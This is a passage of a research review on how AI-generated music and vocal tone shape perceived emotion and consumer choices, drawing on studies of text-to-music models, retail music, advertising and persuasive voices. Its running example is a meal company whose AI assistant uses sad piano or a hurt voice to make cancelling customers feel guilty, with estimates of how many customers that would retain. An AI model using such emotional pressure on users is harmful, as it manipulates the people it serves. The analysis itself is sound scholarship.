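The most detailed test of emotional control in music is *AImoclips* (Go, Han and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose twelve emotion words, three for each combination of high or low valence and high or low arousal:

- pleasant and rousing: happy, excited, energetic
- unpleasant and rousing: angry, anxious, scared
- unpleasant and calm: sad, gloomy, dull
- pleasant and calm: relaxed, calm, tranquil

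The researchers prompted six text-to-music models with only each word and a request for instrumental music, then cut a ten-second clip from each result. They dropped clips with too few ratings, which left 991. The 111 listeners were Korean speakers, most of them under 30. Each heard about 56 clips and rated how pleasant and how rousing the music sounded on nine-point scales, so the ratings measure the emotion listeners perceived in the music.

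Go and colleagues compared these ratings with scores from a dictionary that records how pleasant and how rousing people find the words themselves. They measured how far and in which direction the clips missed the target, but did not report the percentage of clips that conveyed the intended emotion. The systems' average errors were as follows.

| System | Availability | Valence compared with the target | Arousal compared with the target |
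|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM 2 | Open | Less pleasant | Calmer |
| Mustango | Open | Less pleasant | Calmer |
| MusicGen | Open | Less pleasant | More rousing |
| Stable Audio Open | Open | Less pleasant | More rousing |
| Suno v4.5 | Commercial | More pleasant | More rousing |
| Udio v1.5 Allegro | Commercial | More pleasant | More rousing |

Go and colleagues suggest that music from Suno and Udio sounded too pleasant partly because the recordings had higher quality, and people may hear more pleasant emotions in music they enjoy. In an earlier experiment, *AI-Driven Music Generation and Emotion Conversion*, 26 people judged 90 clips, and accuracy again depended on which program made the music.

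All six systems controlled arousal better than valence, and their music sounded more neutral than the words they were given. Listeners could tell rousing music from calm music fairly well, but their ratings for the sad, gloomy and dull clips overlapped heavily with those for the relaxed, calm and tranquil ones. With Suno and Udio, much of the music meant to sound angry, anxious or scared was rated much like the happy music. If the meal company asked one of these systems for sad piano, some of its customers might just hear pleasant, quiet piano.

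Some of these errors may come from the test. People can enjoy furious music without enjoying the idea of anger, so a human composer might also have failed to match the dictionary's score for "angry". The experiment included no human music for comparison. One-word prompts also give a model little information, and a ten-second extract leaves hardly any time for the slower mechanisms of musical emotion, such as a delayed cadence.

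### Newer tests of musical accuracy

Qi, Song and Yu (2026), in *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music*, compared 16 pieces by human composers with 16 by Suno, each meant to express ecstasy, rage, terror or grief. They analysed answers from 283 students without formal musical training, who chose from eight emotions. The students recognised the intended emotion more often in the human pieces, by 25.4 percentage points for rage, 21.5 for ecstasy and 17 for terror. The gap for grief was only 4.2 points, which could easily have arisen by chance.

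This result is compatible with *AImoclips*, in which the systems conveyed rousing emotions most accurately, because the two studies made different comparisons. Go and colleagues measured the distance from a target, and Qi and colleagues measured the distance from human composers. A model can convey rage better than grief and still be further behind humans on rage, if humans are very good at it. For the meal company, the small gap on grief matters more, because it suggests Suno can convey a sad mood about as well as a composer can.

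Developers can also give a music model a reference recording instead of a description. Heydari (2026), in *How Well Do Generative Music Models Follow Emotion Conditioning?*, compared these methods using 1,000 existing tracks. For each track, software estimated the valence and arousal and suggested emotion words. Three open models then generated music from a text combining those words with a description of the track, and two of them also generated music from the recording alone. Text reproduced the emotion better than audio did. With the model InspireMusic, the text version was closer to the original's emotion for 67% of tracks, and the audio version's emotion was almost unrelated to the original's. Heydari suggests that emotion words specify the intended emotion directly, whereas a model given only a recording has to separate the emotion from everything else in the sound.

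Heydari also concludes that the models preserved valence more reliably than arousal, the reverse of the result in *AImoclips*. The smaller average error for valence supports this conclusion, but the correlation between the original and new tracks was higher for arousal (0.61 to 0.67 for the text versions, against 0.44 to 0.52 for valence). This could happen if the original tracks differed more in arousal than in valence.

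No people listened to the music in Heydari's experiment. The same software set the emotional targets and scored the results, so music would have scored well if the software had misclassified its emotion in the same way as the original's. Other software has predicted valence poorly. *Predicting Music Valence and Arousal via Textual and Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, predicted listeners' arousal ratings fairly well, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For valence it scored −0.80, whereas always guessing the average rating would have scored zero.

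AI models and people can also judge speech differently. When Li and colleagues played their recordings to an AI model, its sarcasm ratings depended mostly on speed, while human listeners had relied on loudness. The model's ratings had no reliable relationship to the listeners' ratings. A company that uses software to check the emotion in its audio may therefore misjudge what customers will hear.

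### What listeners feel

For *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2026), Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri had 152 people each listen to four one-minute instrumental tracks in September 2024. Suno generated one calm track and one upbeat track, and a composer at Myndstream, a wellness music company, wrote the other two from the same briefs. One group saw correct labels showing whether AI or a human had composed each track, another saw the labels swapped, and a third saw no labels and had to guess. After each track, listeners rated how strongly they felt emotions such as "relaxed, peaceful". They also said which track in the calm pair and which in the upbeat pair they preferred, and which better conveyed the intended emotion.

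| Question | AI track | Human track |
|---|---|---|
| Which did you prefer? | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Which conveyed the emotion more effectively? | 33.9% | 58.9% |

The remaining answers were "neither" or unclear. Suno's track was chosen by 60.5% of participants in the calm pair and 42.1% in the upbeat pair. MIT Media Lab's *What listeners feel vs what they say* summarizes this as participants often preferring the AI music, which was true only of the calm pair.

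Labels influenced which track people preferred. When the calm AI track had a false "human" label, 72% preferred it, compared with 41% when they knew AI had made it. Without labels, 34 people preferred it, and 32 of them thought a human had written it. The labels made no reliable difference to which track people called more effective, and most answers in all three groups favoured the human tracks.

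The ratings of felt emotion show a smaller difference. The two calm tracks made people about equally relaxed. The human upbeat track made people feel more energetic than Suno's did when the tracks were labeled correctly or not at all, but not when the human track was labeled as AI music. So people who called the human music more effective were partly giving an opinion about it, and their reported feelings support that opinion only for the upbeat pair.

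The experiment used one pair of tracks for each emotion, so any difference in the results could come from the particular tracks rather than from whether AI or a human made them. Ray Chaudhuri also works for Myndstream, which has an interest in the outcome. Anxiety, measured before and after the session, fell in 74 people, rose in 50 and stayed the same in 28. Because everyone heard both kinds of music and nobody sat in silence for comparison, these changes are weak evidence of the effect of either kind.

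### Bodily responses

Researchers can take physical measurements instead of asking for opinions, but the measurements are hard to interpret. In *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* (Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025), 88 people watched 14 short videos, including an advertisement for ice cream and a clip of a boy handling an axe. One group heard existing film music that matched each video's emotional ratings. The other two heard music generated by Stable Audio, one from detailed prompts about the video's content and style and the other from prompts that gave only emotional ratings.

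Viewers' pupils were wider with the two kinds of AI music, at about 4.37 and 4.31 millimetres, than with the human music, at 4.20. Wider pupils can mean more arousal, and viewers also rated their arousal higher with the AI music, at 5.4 and 5.6 out of 9 against 4.9. But skin measurements indicated that the AI music from detailed prompts was the least arousing of the three. Valence ratings were almost the same in all groups.

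Fišer and colleagues suggest that the pupils widened because the AI music was less familiar and took more effort to process. That is plausible, but different people heard each kind of music, and skin resistance varies widely from person to person. Its standard deviation in the human-music group was larger than its average, so a few unusual people could have affected the comparison.

The similar valence ratings do not show that AI music moves people as much as film music does, because the main experiment did not include the same video without music. Without that comparison, researchers cannot tell whether either soundtrack changed viewers' feelings. The pictures may have determined how pleasant the experience was, and both kinds of music may have added little.

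### Labels and emotional responses to music

Knowing that a machine made the music could weaken a listener's response. *Moral echoes* (2026) explains that music works partly through empathy, and that listeners can understand and share the feelings of the people who make it. An AI label should reduce felt emotion if empathy with the maker is important, but it should matter less if emotional contagion is automatic, as Juslin and Västfjäll proposed.

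Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, tested how accurately AI music produces an intended emotion, using 76 tracks from Suno and Stable Audio in 15 styles. They told some of their 178 participants that AI had made the music, told others that it came from film soundtracks, and asked a third group to guess whether a human or AI had made each track. They asked participants to rate the emotions they felt, not those the music expressed.

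When the researchers compared average scores for each track, the soundtrack label raised liking from about 2.9 to 3.2 out of 5 and the intensity of felt emotion from 23 to 29 out of 100. But they found no reliable effect of the label on either measure in a second analysis that accounted for differences between listeners. In that analysis, people with a favourable attitude to AI liked the music more and felt stronger emotion, whichever label they had seen.

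Stammer and colleagues conclude that attitudes to AI largely explain the apparent effect of the label. But they assigned people to groups at random, so attitudes should have been similar in each group and could not easily have produced the difference. Another explanation is that the first analysis made a small difference look more certain than it was, which can happen when researchers compare tracks without allowing for the variation between listeners. The second analysis doesn't rule out an effect, because its results are compatible with anything from a slight negative effect of the soundtrack label on felt emotion to a moderate positive one.

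Other experiments have also produced conflicting results. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* describes one in which people rated eight pop excerpts, half credited to a human and half to an AI with a name like "TuneSoft". The AI label did not lower the ratings. In contrast, Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports on research by Wu and Holmes with 399 Americans. In their first study, people heard piano and orchestral works by composers such as Beethoven and Debussy, without being told who wrote them. The more strongly they believed that a computer had composed a piece, the less likely they were to imagine a story while listening. This could weaken the effect of visual imagery, although people may also have guessed "computer" because a piece had failed to engage them. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a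 short review of this research, finds that the effects vary with the genre, the response measured and the design of the experiment.

### Why liking, recognition and feeling differ

Recognising an emotion in a sound is a judgement about the sound, while feeling that emotion also depends on the listener's history and situation. Liking the sound depends on the quality of the recording, personal taste and beliefs about who made it.

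How well listeners recognise the intended emotion, how much they like the audio and how it affects their feelings can differ. A customer might recognise the sadness in the assistant's voice, dislike the voice and still feel guilty. Another might enjoy the piano and feel slightly calmer without noticing that it was meant to be sad. High satisfaction scores would not show whether the meal company's audio had changed anyone's feelings, and a low score for emotional accuracy would not show that the audio had no effect.

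### How far the results apply to newer systems

Companies have replaced several of the systems in these experiments. Stammer and colleagues used Suno v3.5 and *AImoclips* used v4.5, both older than v6. Fišer and colleagues generated their music in spring 2024 and judged a later version of Stable Audio to be much better. The synthetic voices in Bruder and colleagues' experiment were almost four years old by late 2026. None of these experiments tested Eleven v4, GPT-Live or the Gemini 3.8 voice models.

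Better models could make a considerable difference. In Stammer and colleagues' experiment, Suno's tracks scored 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's for liking and 4.4 points higher for felt emotion, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the label. The gaps between AI and human performance are therefore probably smaller now than in the published figures.

Even a perfect imitation of an actor would not give a company full control over the emotion listeners hear, because listeners also misidentify emotions in human voices. Participants misidentified the emotion in about a fifth of the human recordings in Fan and Liu's study and a third in Bruder and colleagues' study, even though each recording was made by a trained speaker or actor trying to convey a single emotion.

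## How music and background sound affect what people buy and choose

The meal company gains from a customer's guilt only if it changes what the customer does. Researchers have mostly studied this step from feeling to action with human-made music in shops and advertisements. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Background Music on Customers*, Trompeta, Karantinou and colleagues (2020) call music the most studied atmospheric feature of service businesses.

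Sound can also influence what people choose without changing how they feel. The sound of the sizzling pan might remind a caller that the boxes save cooking time. Researchers would need to measure both mood and sales to distinguish this effect from one that works through emotion.

### Routes from sound to choice

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore argued in 1983 that people use their feelings as information. When a question is complicated, people often consult how they feel about it, and they can mistake a feeling from another source for a reaction to what they are judging. Schwarz and Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days, and people reached on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather, apparently because the question reminded people why they felt gloomy. On this theory,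 the piano should influence callers less once they notice it. The original effect may be weaker than it looked, though, because Yap and colleagues (2017) tested the influence of mood on life satisfaction nine times and found smaller and less consistent effects.

Paul Slovic and his colleagues described a related shortcut, the affect heuristic, in which people judge an option by their feelings about the option itself. People who like nuclear power, for example, tend to think it both useful and safe, although a useful technology can easily be dangerous. In one of the group's experiments, people who read that a technology had large benefits lowered their estimates of its risks, even though they had read nothing about the risks. If a pleasant sound makes an option feel good, the option should therefore seem both more rewarding and less risky, especially when people have to decide quickly.

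Conditioning can attach a pleasant feeling to a tune, and in theory it can also transfer the pleasant feeling of a tune to a product. A product that people repeatedly see while hearing music they like should become more attractive to them, even after the music stops. Conditioning should affect only the product paired with the music, whereas mood should affect every product in the room. *Comparing mood-induction and affective conditioning as mechanisms influencing product evaluation* points out that most researchers test only one of these mechanisms, as if the other had to be wrong.

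Music may also affect buying by changing people's arousal and pace. Fast or loud music may speed people up, while slow or quiet music may calm them, which changes how long they browse and how carefully they think. This could change how much people buy without changing which brand they prefer.

The remaining route is musical fit, in which music brings related ideas to mind and makes options connected with them easier to think of. Accordion music may make a British shopper think of France and then notice the French wine. Fit should therefore shift choices towards the matching product even if the shopper's mood stays the same.

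### Gorn's pens

Gerald Gorn's 1982 experiment is the best-known evidence for conditioning. Students saw a slide of a light blue or beige pen while listening to a minute of music, either a song from the film *Grease* or classical Indian music, which most of them disliked. They could then take home a pen in either colour. With the liked music, 79% took the colour on the slide, compared with 30% with the disliked music. Marketing textbooks soon treated this as proof that advertisers could condition preferences.

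In 1989, Kellaris and Cox published three experiments in *The Effects of Background Music in Advertising* that examined whether the students had guessed what Gorn wanted. They suspected this because Gorn had told the students that the study was about music for a pen commercial, and the students had to walk to opposite sides of the room for different coloured pens.

The first experiment used 299 students, yellow and white pens, and two orchestral pieces. Students rated their liking for the Mozart piece at 6.01 out of 7 and for the Milhaud piece at 1.37. The researchers passed round a box of mixed pens instead of sending students across the room. The yellow pens wrote in blue and the white ones in black, so the ink on a later questionnaire showed which pen each student had chosen. Among students who heard Mozart, 56% chose the advertised colour, compared with 59% of those who heard Milhaud.

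Mozart may have appealed to students less than the music from *Grease*, so another experiment, with 171 students, used the Beatles' "Twist and Shout" and a raga by Ravi Shankar. Half the students went through Gorn's original procedure, and 54% of those who heard the Beatles chose the advertised pen, against 49% of those who heard the raga. With the box of mixed pens, the figures were 58% and 60%. Neither difference was statistically reliable.

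In the remaining experiment, the researchers played no music. They described Gorn's procedure to 136 students and asked them to imagine hearing a pleasant or unpleasant piece while looking at the pen. Of those who imagined pleasant music, 64% chose the advertised colour, compared with 36% of those who imagined unpleasant music. Students could apparently produce a result like Gorn's by acting as they thought people would. When the researchers questioned 75 of them afterwards, 29% had worked out the hypothesis.

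Guesswork cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the students who heard the Beatles under Gorn's own procedure had the same clues and showed no clear effect. Chance may have exaggerated the original result. The null results do not rule out a smaller effect. Based on a rough calculation from the counts in the Mozart experiment, liked music could still have an advantage of up to about nine percentage points, which is far below Gorn's 49 but would still matter commercially.

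Other attempts have mostly failed. Pitt and Abratt (1988), in *Music in Advertisements for Unmentionable Products*, tried the method with products people find embarrassing to discuss, and it did not influence their choices. FORRT's *The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two later papers by Ivar Vermeulen, Camiel Beukeboom and colleagues. The three studies in the 2014 paper showed no effect when their results were combined. The second paper reported a weak effect for products people care little about, and none for products that matter more to them.

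The pen experiments tested a single exposure of about a minute. According to conditioning theory, repetition should strengthen the effect, and Kellaris and Cox accept that it may occur under better conditions. One pleasant tune on a meal company's cancellation call is unlikely to have much effect. A chime that customers hear with every delivery for two years is much closer to conditioning, but the experiments did not test anything like it.

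### Tempo, loudness and the supermarket

In a 1982 study, Ronald Milliman varied the tempo of the music in one American supermarket over nine weeks. Slow music had at most 72 beats a minute and fast music at least 94. Shoppers took about 128 seconds to walk between two points in the store with slow music and 109 seconds with fast music. Daily sales were 38% higher with slow music than with fast music.

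The natural explanation for the higher sales is that people who walk slowly pass more shelves per trip and have time to look at them, even if they feel no happier. But a supermarket's sales vary from day to day for many reasons, and Milliman had only a few weeks of data from a single shop, so the 38% gain in sales is harder to believe than the slower walking.

A much larger field study found a smaller effect. University of Bath's *In-store music makes supermarket shoppers spend more* (2023) describes experiments in a Stockholm supermarket chain that covered about 150,000 shopping trips. Music raised spending by more than 10% from Monday to Thursday, but not at the weekend. It made no difference whether the shops played a playlist of instrumental "elevator music" or one of current songs with vocals.

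The researchers think that weekday shoppers are mentally tired, and that pleasant music lifts their mood, so they scrutinise their purchases less. By the weekend, they think, shoppers are already happier and have more time. This fits the idea that people rely on feelings when they lack the energy to deliberate. But it remains an interpretation, because weekday and weekend shoppers also differ in what they plan to buy, who they shop with and how crowded the shop is. The researchers also believe the effect extends to retired people, because the working week shapes everyone's routine. If it does, tiredness from work is a less complete explanation.

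Loudness can change which products people choose. In *Sounds like a healthy retail atmospheric strategy*, Biswas, Lund and Szocs studied music and background noise in places that sell food. Quiet sound led people towards healthier food and loud sound towards less healthy food, which the researchers attribute to quiet sound relaxing people and loud sound exciting them. The results for noise suggest that the effect does not depend on melody or musical taste.

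Pace probably matters less on the telephone, because a caller who wants to cancel isn't browsing and a slower call might only annoy them. A shopping app that plays generated music while people browse would be closer to Milliman's supermarket.

### French and German wine

The best-known test of musical fit took place in a British supermarket in the 1990s. Adrian North, David Hargreaves and Jennifer McKendrick set up a display of four French and four German wines, matched for price and sweetness. For two weeks, the display played French accordion music and German brass-band music on alternate days.

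| Music | French bottles sold | German bottles sold | French share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| German | 12 | 22 | 35% |

Few of the shoppers who answered a questionnaire thought the music had influenced them. Mood is an unlikely explanation, since it is hard to see why accordion music would put people in the mood for French wine in particular. Conditioning is also unlikely, because the display held wine from more than one country whichever type of music was playing.

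The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The experiment involved only 82 bottles, and people who bought several at once or shopped together did not make independent choices. The shoppers had already stopped at a wine display with similar bottles at similar prices. North, Sheridan and Areni (2015) later concluded that such cues work better on people who have a lot on their minds, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Background Music Influences Buying Behavior*. The article adds that music may not persuade buyers to abandon their usual preferences.

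Music's fit with a product and the listener's feelings can also act together. *The impact of background music style on price thresholds* notes that people generally spend more on food and drink when they hear classical music than when they hear pop. Fit might explain this, since classical music suggests luxury. But in the paper's own study, the style of music had no significant influence on the lowest price people found acceptable, and its other effects on acceptable prices depended on the product and on how much pleasure people felt.

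The kitchen sounds may be a better investment for the meal company than the sad piano, because they only have to remind strangers of dinner, not make them feel a particular emotion. They could still put off a customer who associates the boxes with an hour of chopping vegetables.

### Music and pictures in political advertisements

Choosing a candidate differs from choosing wine, because many voters start with a firm preference. Ted Brader tested the effect of emotional advertising on 286 people during the 1998 Democratic primary for governor of Massachusetts. They watched a news programme with a campaign advertisement in one of the breaks, either a hopeful one or a worrying one about crime and drugs. Each script had a plain version and an emotional version, which added uplifting music and warm pictures of children to the hopeful script, and tense music and harsh pictures to the worrying one.

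The hopeful music and pictures made people more interested in the campaign and more willing to vote, but also made their choice depend more on which candidate they already preferred. The frightening version made people more attentive to new information and easier to persuade. Brader's results suggest that enthusiasm strengthens existing habits, while anxiety leads people to reconsider them.

Brader kept the spoken words the same within each pair, so his experiment comes close to a matched-content test. But he changed the music and pictures together, and a viewer might have reacted the same way to a silent film of children in a playground. The results show that emotional presentation can affect political choices, but not how much of that effect comes from sound.

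If the same pattern applied to subscriptions, a company would do best to cheer up customers inclined to stay and unsettle those about to leave. However, Brader did not study subscription decisions, and unsettling customers might also make them hang up.

### Win sounds and risky choices

Many slot machines play their win jingles even when the player gets back less than they bet. In 2014, Mike Dixon, Kevin Harrigan and colleagues published an experiment in which 96 gamblers played a simulated slot machine with and without winning sounds. The sounds increased arousal, measured by the body's responses and the players' own reports, and most players preferred the machine that had them. Players overestimated how often they had won by 24% with the sounds on and 15% with them off.

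Only the sound differed between the two sessions, so the result isolates the effect of sound unusually well. The jingles apparently made wins more memorable, or made some losses feel like wins, without increasing the machine's payouts. However, people who misremember winning do not necessarily make riskier bets.

Mariya Cherkasova and colleagues (2018) gave 131 healthy volunteers two gambling tasks. Each volunteer played one of them with sounds and pictures added to the wins. In one task, people chose between two lotteries with the odds on the screen, and those who got the extra cues took more risks. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked less at the odds, and their pupils widened more while they were deciding. In the other task, people had to learn from experience which decks of cards were profitable, and the cues had no effect on their choices.

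As in Brader's work, the sounds came with pictures, so the effect may not be due to sound alone. The lottery result fits the affect heuristic, since people seemed to give less weight to a prize's probability when the prize was more exciting. But the card task showed no effect, so jingles may not encourage risk-taking in general. They may encourage it mainly when people could look up the odds but the celebration distracts them from checking.

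### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect. One, *Setting the tone with the tune* (Garlin and Owen, 2006), combined 148 effects from 32 studies of background music in shops and similar places, and found small to moderate effects. A later one, *Calibrating 30 years of experimental research* (Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl), combined 66 studies of music, scent and colour. Its music results compare places with music to the same or similar places without it. The last column below converts each correlation into a difference in standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size.

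| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with music | Approximate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 11 | 2,441 | 0.04 (not reliable) | 0.08 |
| Pleasure | 12 | 2,489 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Satisfaction | 5 | 877 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Buying and visiting | 19 | 3,116 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

"Buying and visiting" combines intentions with actual spending, and someone who says they will return to a shop may never do so. A correlation of 0.13 means that the presence of music accounts for less than 2% of the differences between shoppers. This can be consistent with the gain of over 10% in Stockholm because grocery bills vary widely. If their standard deviation were as large as the average bill, a 10% gain would be only a tenth of a standard deviation.

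Milliman's theory could still be right even though the meta-analysis found no clear effect on arousal. The meta-analysis mostly compares some music with none, so the exciting effects of fast music and the calming effects of slow music could cancel each other out. Individual estimates for arousal ranged from −0.27 to 0.27. For the same reason, the averages are of little use for comparing sad music with happy music, which is the comparison that matters most for emotional manipulation.

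Published experiments may also exaggerate the effects, because researchers and journals prefer positive results. Only two of the 66 studies were unpublished papers. Roschk and colleagues calculated how many missing studies with null results would make each average statistically unreliable. The number was 314 for buying and visiting, well above the usual benchmark of 105, but 77 for pleasure, barely above the benchmark of 70. This calculation is a weak safeguard because it assumes that the missing studies average zero effect, when some may have found that music put customers off. It also does not correct the size of the average, so the effects could be real but smaller.

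For buying and visiting, Roschk and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 in real places and 0.08 in imaginary ones, although the difference was not statistically reliable. They had expected the opposite pattern, because laboratory participants have few distractions and often show larger effects than people do in real life. Music seemed to matter more in services such as restaurants (0.20) than in shops (0.11), and the correlation was only 0.02 in three online samples. AI companies reach most of their customers through phones and computers, so the supermarket evidence may not apply to them. But three samples are very few, and background music on a website is a poor guide to a conversation in which the customer has to listen.

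Evidence from the advertising industry is less favourable to music. WARC's *Effectiveness of music in advertising* quotes a 2008 summary in which the research company Millward Brown found advertisements with music slightly more enjoyable but concluded that "the use of music has no effect on persuasion". This may only mean that advertisements with and without music are about equally persuasive on average. Advertisers who leave out music may have a strong message that does not need it.

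### How a small change in mood affects a choice

Suppose the piano shifts a caller's mood by 0.4 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of mood shifts the caller's inclination to keep the subscription by 0.2 standard deviations. The effect that passes through mood is the product of the two steps:

0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 standard deviations

The figures are illustrative, but 0.4 is not unreasonable. *Effects of music on affective responses to acute exercise* (2025) combined 507 effects from 59 studies and found that music made people feel better during exercise by about 0.40 standard deviations. Music may improve mood less during a telephone call. If it improved mood by 0.20, as Roschk and colleagues' figure for pleasure implies, the effect through mood would be only 0.04.

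To estimate the effect on cancellations, suppose that callers' inclination to stay follows a bell curve and that those above a certain point keep the subscription. If half the callers would have stayed anyway, a shift of 0.08 standard deviations raises the proportion to about 53.2%. If only 10% would have stayed, it rises to about 11.5%. With 100,000 cancellation calls a year, the company would keep roughly 3,200 extra customers in the first case and 1,500 in the second by playing the piano.

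No individual caller could tell that the piano had made the difference, and most would have decided the same way without it. Researchers could easily miss the effect too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 53.2%, they would need about 3,800 callers in each group, many more than took part in any of the pen, political or gambling experiments. A large company could collect that many calls in a few weeks. Small effects therefore matter most to those who can apply them cheaply to many people, who are also best placed to measure them.

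The calculation depends on the second figure measuring a causal effect of mood on cancelling. Callers who like the food may be in a better mood and also think better of the company, so they cancel less often. The correlation between mood and cancelling would then exaggerate how much the piano could reduce cancellations. Assigning the sound at random lets the researcher measure its effect on mood, but not the effect of mood on cancelling, because the moods themselves were not assigned at random.

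The sound may also affect the choice in ways other than changing mood, and the total effect is the sum of them all. Kitchen sounds might add 0.05 through musical fit to the mood effect of 0.08, for a total of 0.13. If callers instead find the piano manipulative and this subtracts 0.10, the total falls to −0.02 and the company loses customers, even though the piano changed their mood as planned. The mood effect itself could also be positive or negative, since cheerful callers might stay because the service feels pleasant or cancel because they feel confident enough to cook for themselves.

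### Advertisements with AI-generated music

Experiments on purchases have only recently begun to use generated music. For a field test in *Generative AI-Enabled Music Generation in Marketing and Consumer Response*, Iversen (2026) made two versions of a 15-second animated house paint advertisement. One had music from Suno and the other had a royalty-free track. He used the phrase "Chill melodic lofi beat" to get both. The advertisements ran on Facebook and Instagram in Germany for ten days in autumn 2024.

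| Music | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | 23,055 | 206 | 0.89% |
| Royalty-free | 29,625 | 246 | 0.83% |

The difference could easily have arisen by chance. The data are compatible with a click rate anywhere from about 12% lower to about 28% higher with the Suno music, so they do not establish that the two tracks were equally effective. The advertisements had equal budgets, but Meta's software showed one far more often and may have picked somewhat different audiences. There was also no silent version for comparison, and many people scroll through social media with the sound off, so perhaps neither track influenced anyone.

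Langhorst (2026) tested whether knowing that music is AI-generated changes its commercial effect. She showed 132 people a fashion advertisement for Gucci or Mango, always with the same music, and told some that AI had generated it and others that a human had composed it. The AI label made the advertisement less enjoyable but had no significant effect on whether people intended to buy. This difference between enjoyment and intention agrees with the industry evidence, although with so few participants the study could have missed a modest effect on intention.

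Labeling music as AI-made may affect people's public choices more than their private ones. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) describes three studies in which 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music in principle. After listening for up to a minute, they rated the same song about equally whether it was labeled AI or human. But even people who enjoyed the AI music were 15–25% less willing to endorse it. A brand that wants customers to share its song therefore has more reason to worry about the label than one that wants quiet music behind a sales call.

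These experiments compare AI music with human music, or one label with another. None compares generated music in different moods, or generated music with silence, so they cannot show whether a company can change purchases by asking software for music with a particular emotion. Testing this would no longer cost much. Iversen's whole campaign cost €200. To have a good chance of confirming a difference as small as the one he observed, an advertiser would need to show each version more than 300,000 times, which would cost about €2,500 at the same prices.

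## How tone of voice affects persuasion and choice

Tone of voice may be harder to ignore than background music, because a caller can tune out the piano behind the meal company's assistant but has to listen to the voice to find out what it is offering. A hurt tone might make the caller feel guilty about cancelling. Tone can also influence a choice without making the listener emotional, because people listen to a voice for clues to what the speaker thinks. A confident tone, for example, might make a month's pause sound like a good idea.

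In many earlier experiments on persuasive voices, researchers changed one feature at a time, for example by asking actors to speak faster or by electronically altering the pitch of a recording. This showed the effect of a single feature, but the researchers chose the high and low settings fairly arbitrarily, and people who want to persuade somebody may not talk that way.

### Human speakers who try to persuade

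In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) let speakers choose how to sound persuasive. They asked 24 people to read the same favourable review of a television aloud twice, once as they normally would and once in a way that might persuade someone to buy it. The speakers could not change the words, and a raffle for a $50 gift card gave them an incentive to be persuasive. Then 713 other people each heard one recording and rated the television.

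The researchers repeated the experiment with more speakers, and later replaced the television with a short task of guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Speakers wrote their own reviews of the task, but each still read the same words in both versions.

| What listeners heard | Listeners | Outcome | Normal voice | Persuading voice | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
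| Television review | 713 | Attitude, out of 7 | 5.01 | 5.17 | 0.15 |
| Television review, more speakers | 1,104 | Attitude, out of 7 | 4.78 | 4.98 | 0.18 |
| Review of the task | 1,086 | Attitude, out of 7 | 4.51 | 4.86 | 0.28 |
| Review of the task | 1,313 | Chose the recommended task | 76% | 81% | About 0.19 |

The last difference is a rough conversion from the odds of choosing the task. All four differences are small, and similar in size to the average effects of music in shops. The result in the top row only just reached statistical significance, but the larger experiments found effects in the same direction.

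The bottom row matters most because those listeners were choosing the task they would do for the rest of the session. The persuading voice won over about one extra person in twenty. However, the recordings came from only two speakers. The researchers chose them because their loudness changed in the typical way while other features of their voices stayed fairly steady. They acknowledge that they may have picked unusually effective persuaders.

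These tests compared speech with matched content, so the differences must come from the way people spoke. They did not test emotional influence, though, because the speakers were recommending something rather than trying to sound sad or hurt, and nobody asked the listeners how they felt.

### Why listeners resist a persuasive voice less than persuasive words

People often become less receptive when they realise that someone is trying to persuade them. Van Zant and Berger found evidence against the idea that a persuasive voice avoids this reaction because listeners don't notice it. In their first experiment, half the listeners read a notice saying that the manufacturer had paid for the review. The notice lowered ratings of the television from 5.18 to 5.00 but did not reliably reduce the benefit of the persuading voice. In the next experiment, some speakers said that they wanted to convince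 the listener to buy. Ratings fell by more, from 5.08 to 4.70, but the persuading voice still helped about as much as it did without the announcement.

In the experiment with 1,086 listeners, half the speakers had written their reviews to persuade someone and half had not. Listeners rated how obvious the attempt to persuade was. A persuading voice raised this rating by 0.38 points out of 7, about as much as persuasive wording did (0.41). But only the voice made people like the task more. People liked it slightly less after reviews with persuasive wording than after ordinary ones, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

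The untrained speakers persuaded better with their voices than with their wording, but this does not establish that tone generally beats argument. They were mostly students with a few sentences to praise a simple task, and their persuasive reviews used slightly more tentative words than their ordinary ones. A professional copywriter or a language model might have written more persuasive reviews.

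The researchers attribute the effect to confidence. Listeners thought speakers who were trying to persuade sounded more certain of their opinions, and in the choice experiment this certainty seemed to influence listeners by suggesting that the speakers really had enjoyed the task. The speakers also came across as more likeable and more knowledgeable, but neither impression explained people's choices. Ratings of sincerity rose from 5.10 to 5.61, even though listeners could tell that the speakers were trying to persuade them.

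People tend to assume that speakers plan their words but have less control over how they sound. An exaggerated claim is therefore easy to dismiss. But few people could say exactly how confident someone who likes a television should sound, so listeners give the speaker the benefit of the doubt.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers randomly assigned the voices but could not randomly assign impressions of confidence. In the television experiments, listeners also rated the product before they rated the speaker, so liking the television may have made the reviewer seem more confident.

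The explanation also doesn't fit an AI assistant well. The assistant has never tried a meal from the box, and its confident tone may come from a line in the company's prompt. A caller who knows this has no reason to treat the tone as a sign of real enthusiasm. Fan and Liu found that people trusted a voice less when they believed it was artificial, which suggests that some listeners do discount the tone for this reason.

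### Loudness, pitch and pace

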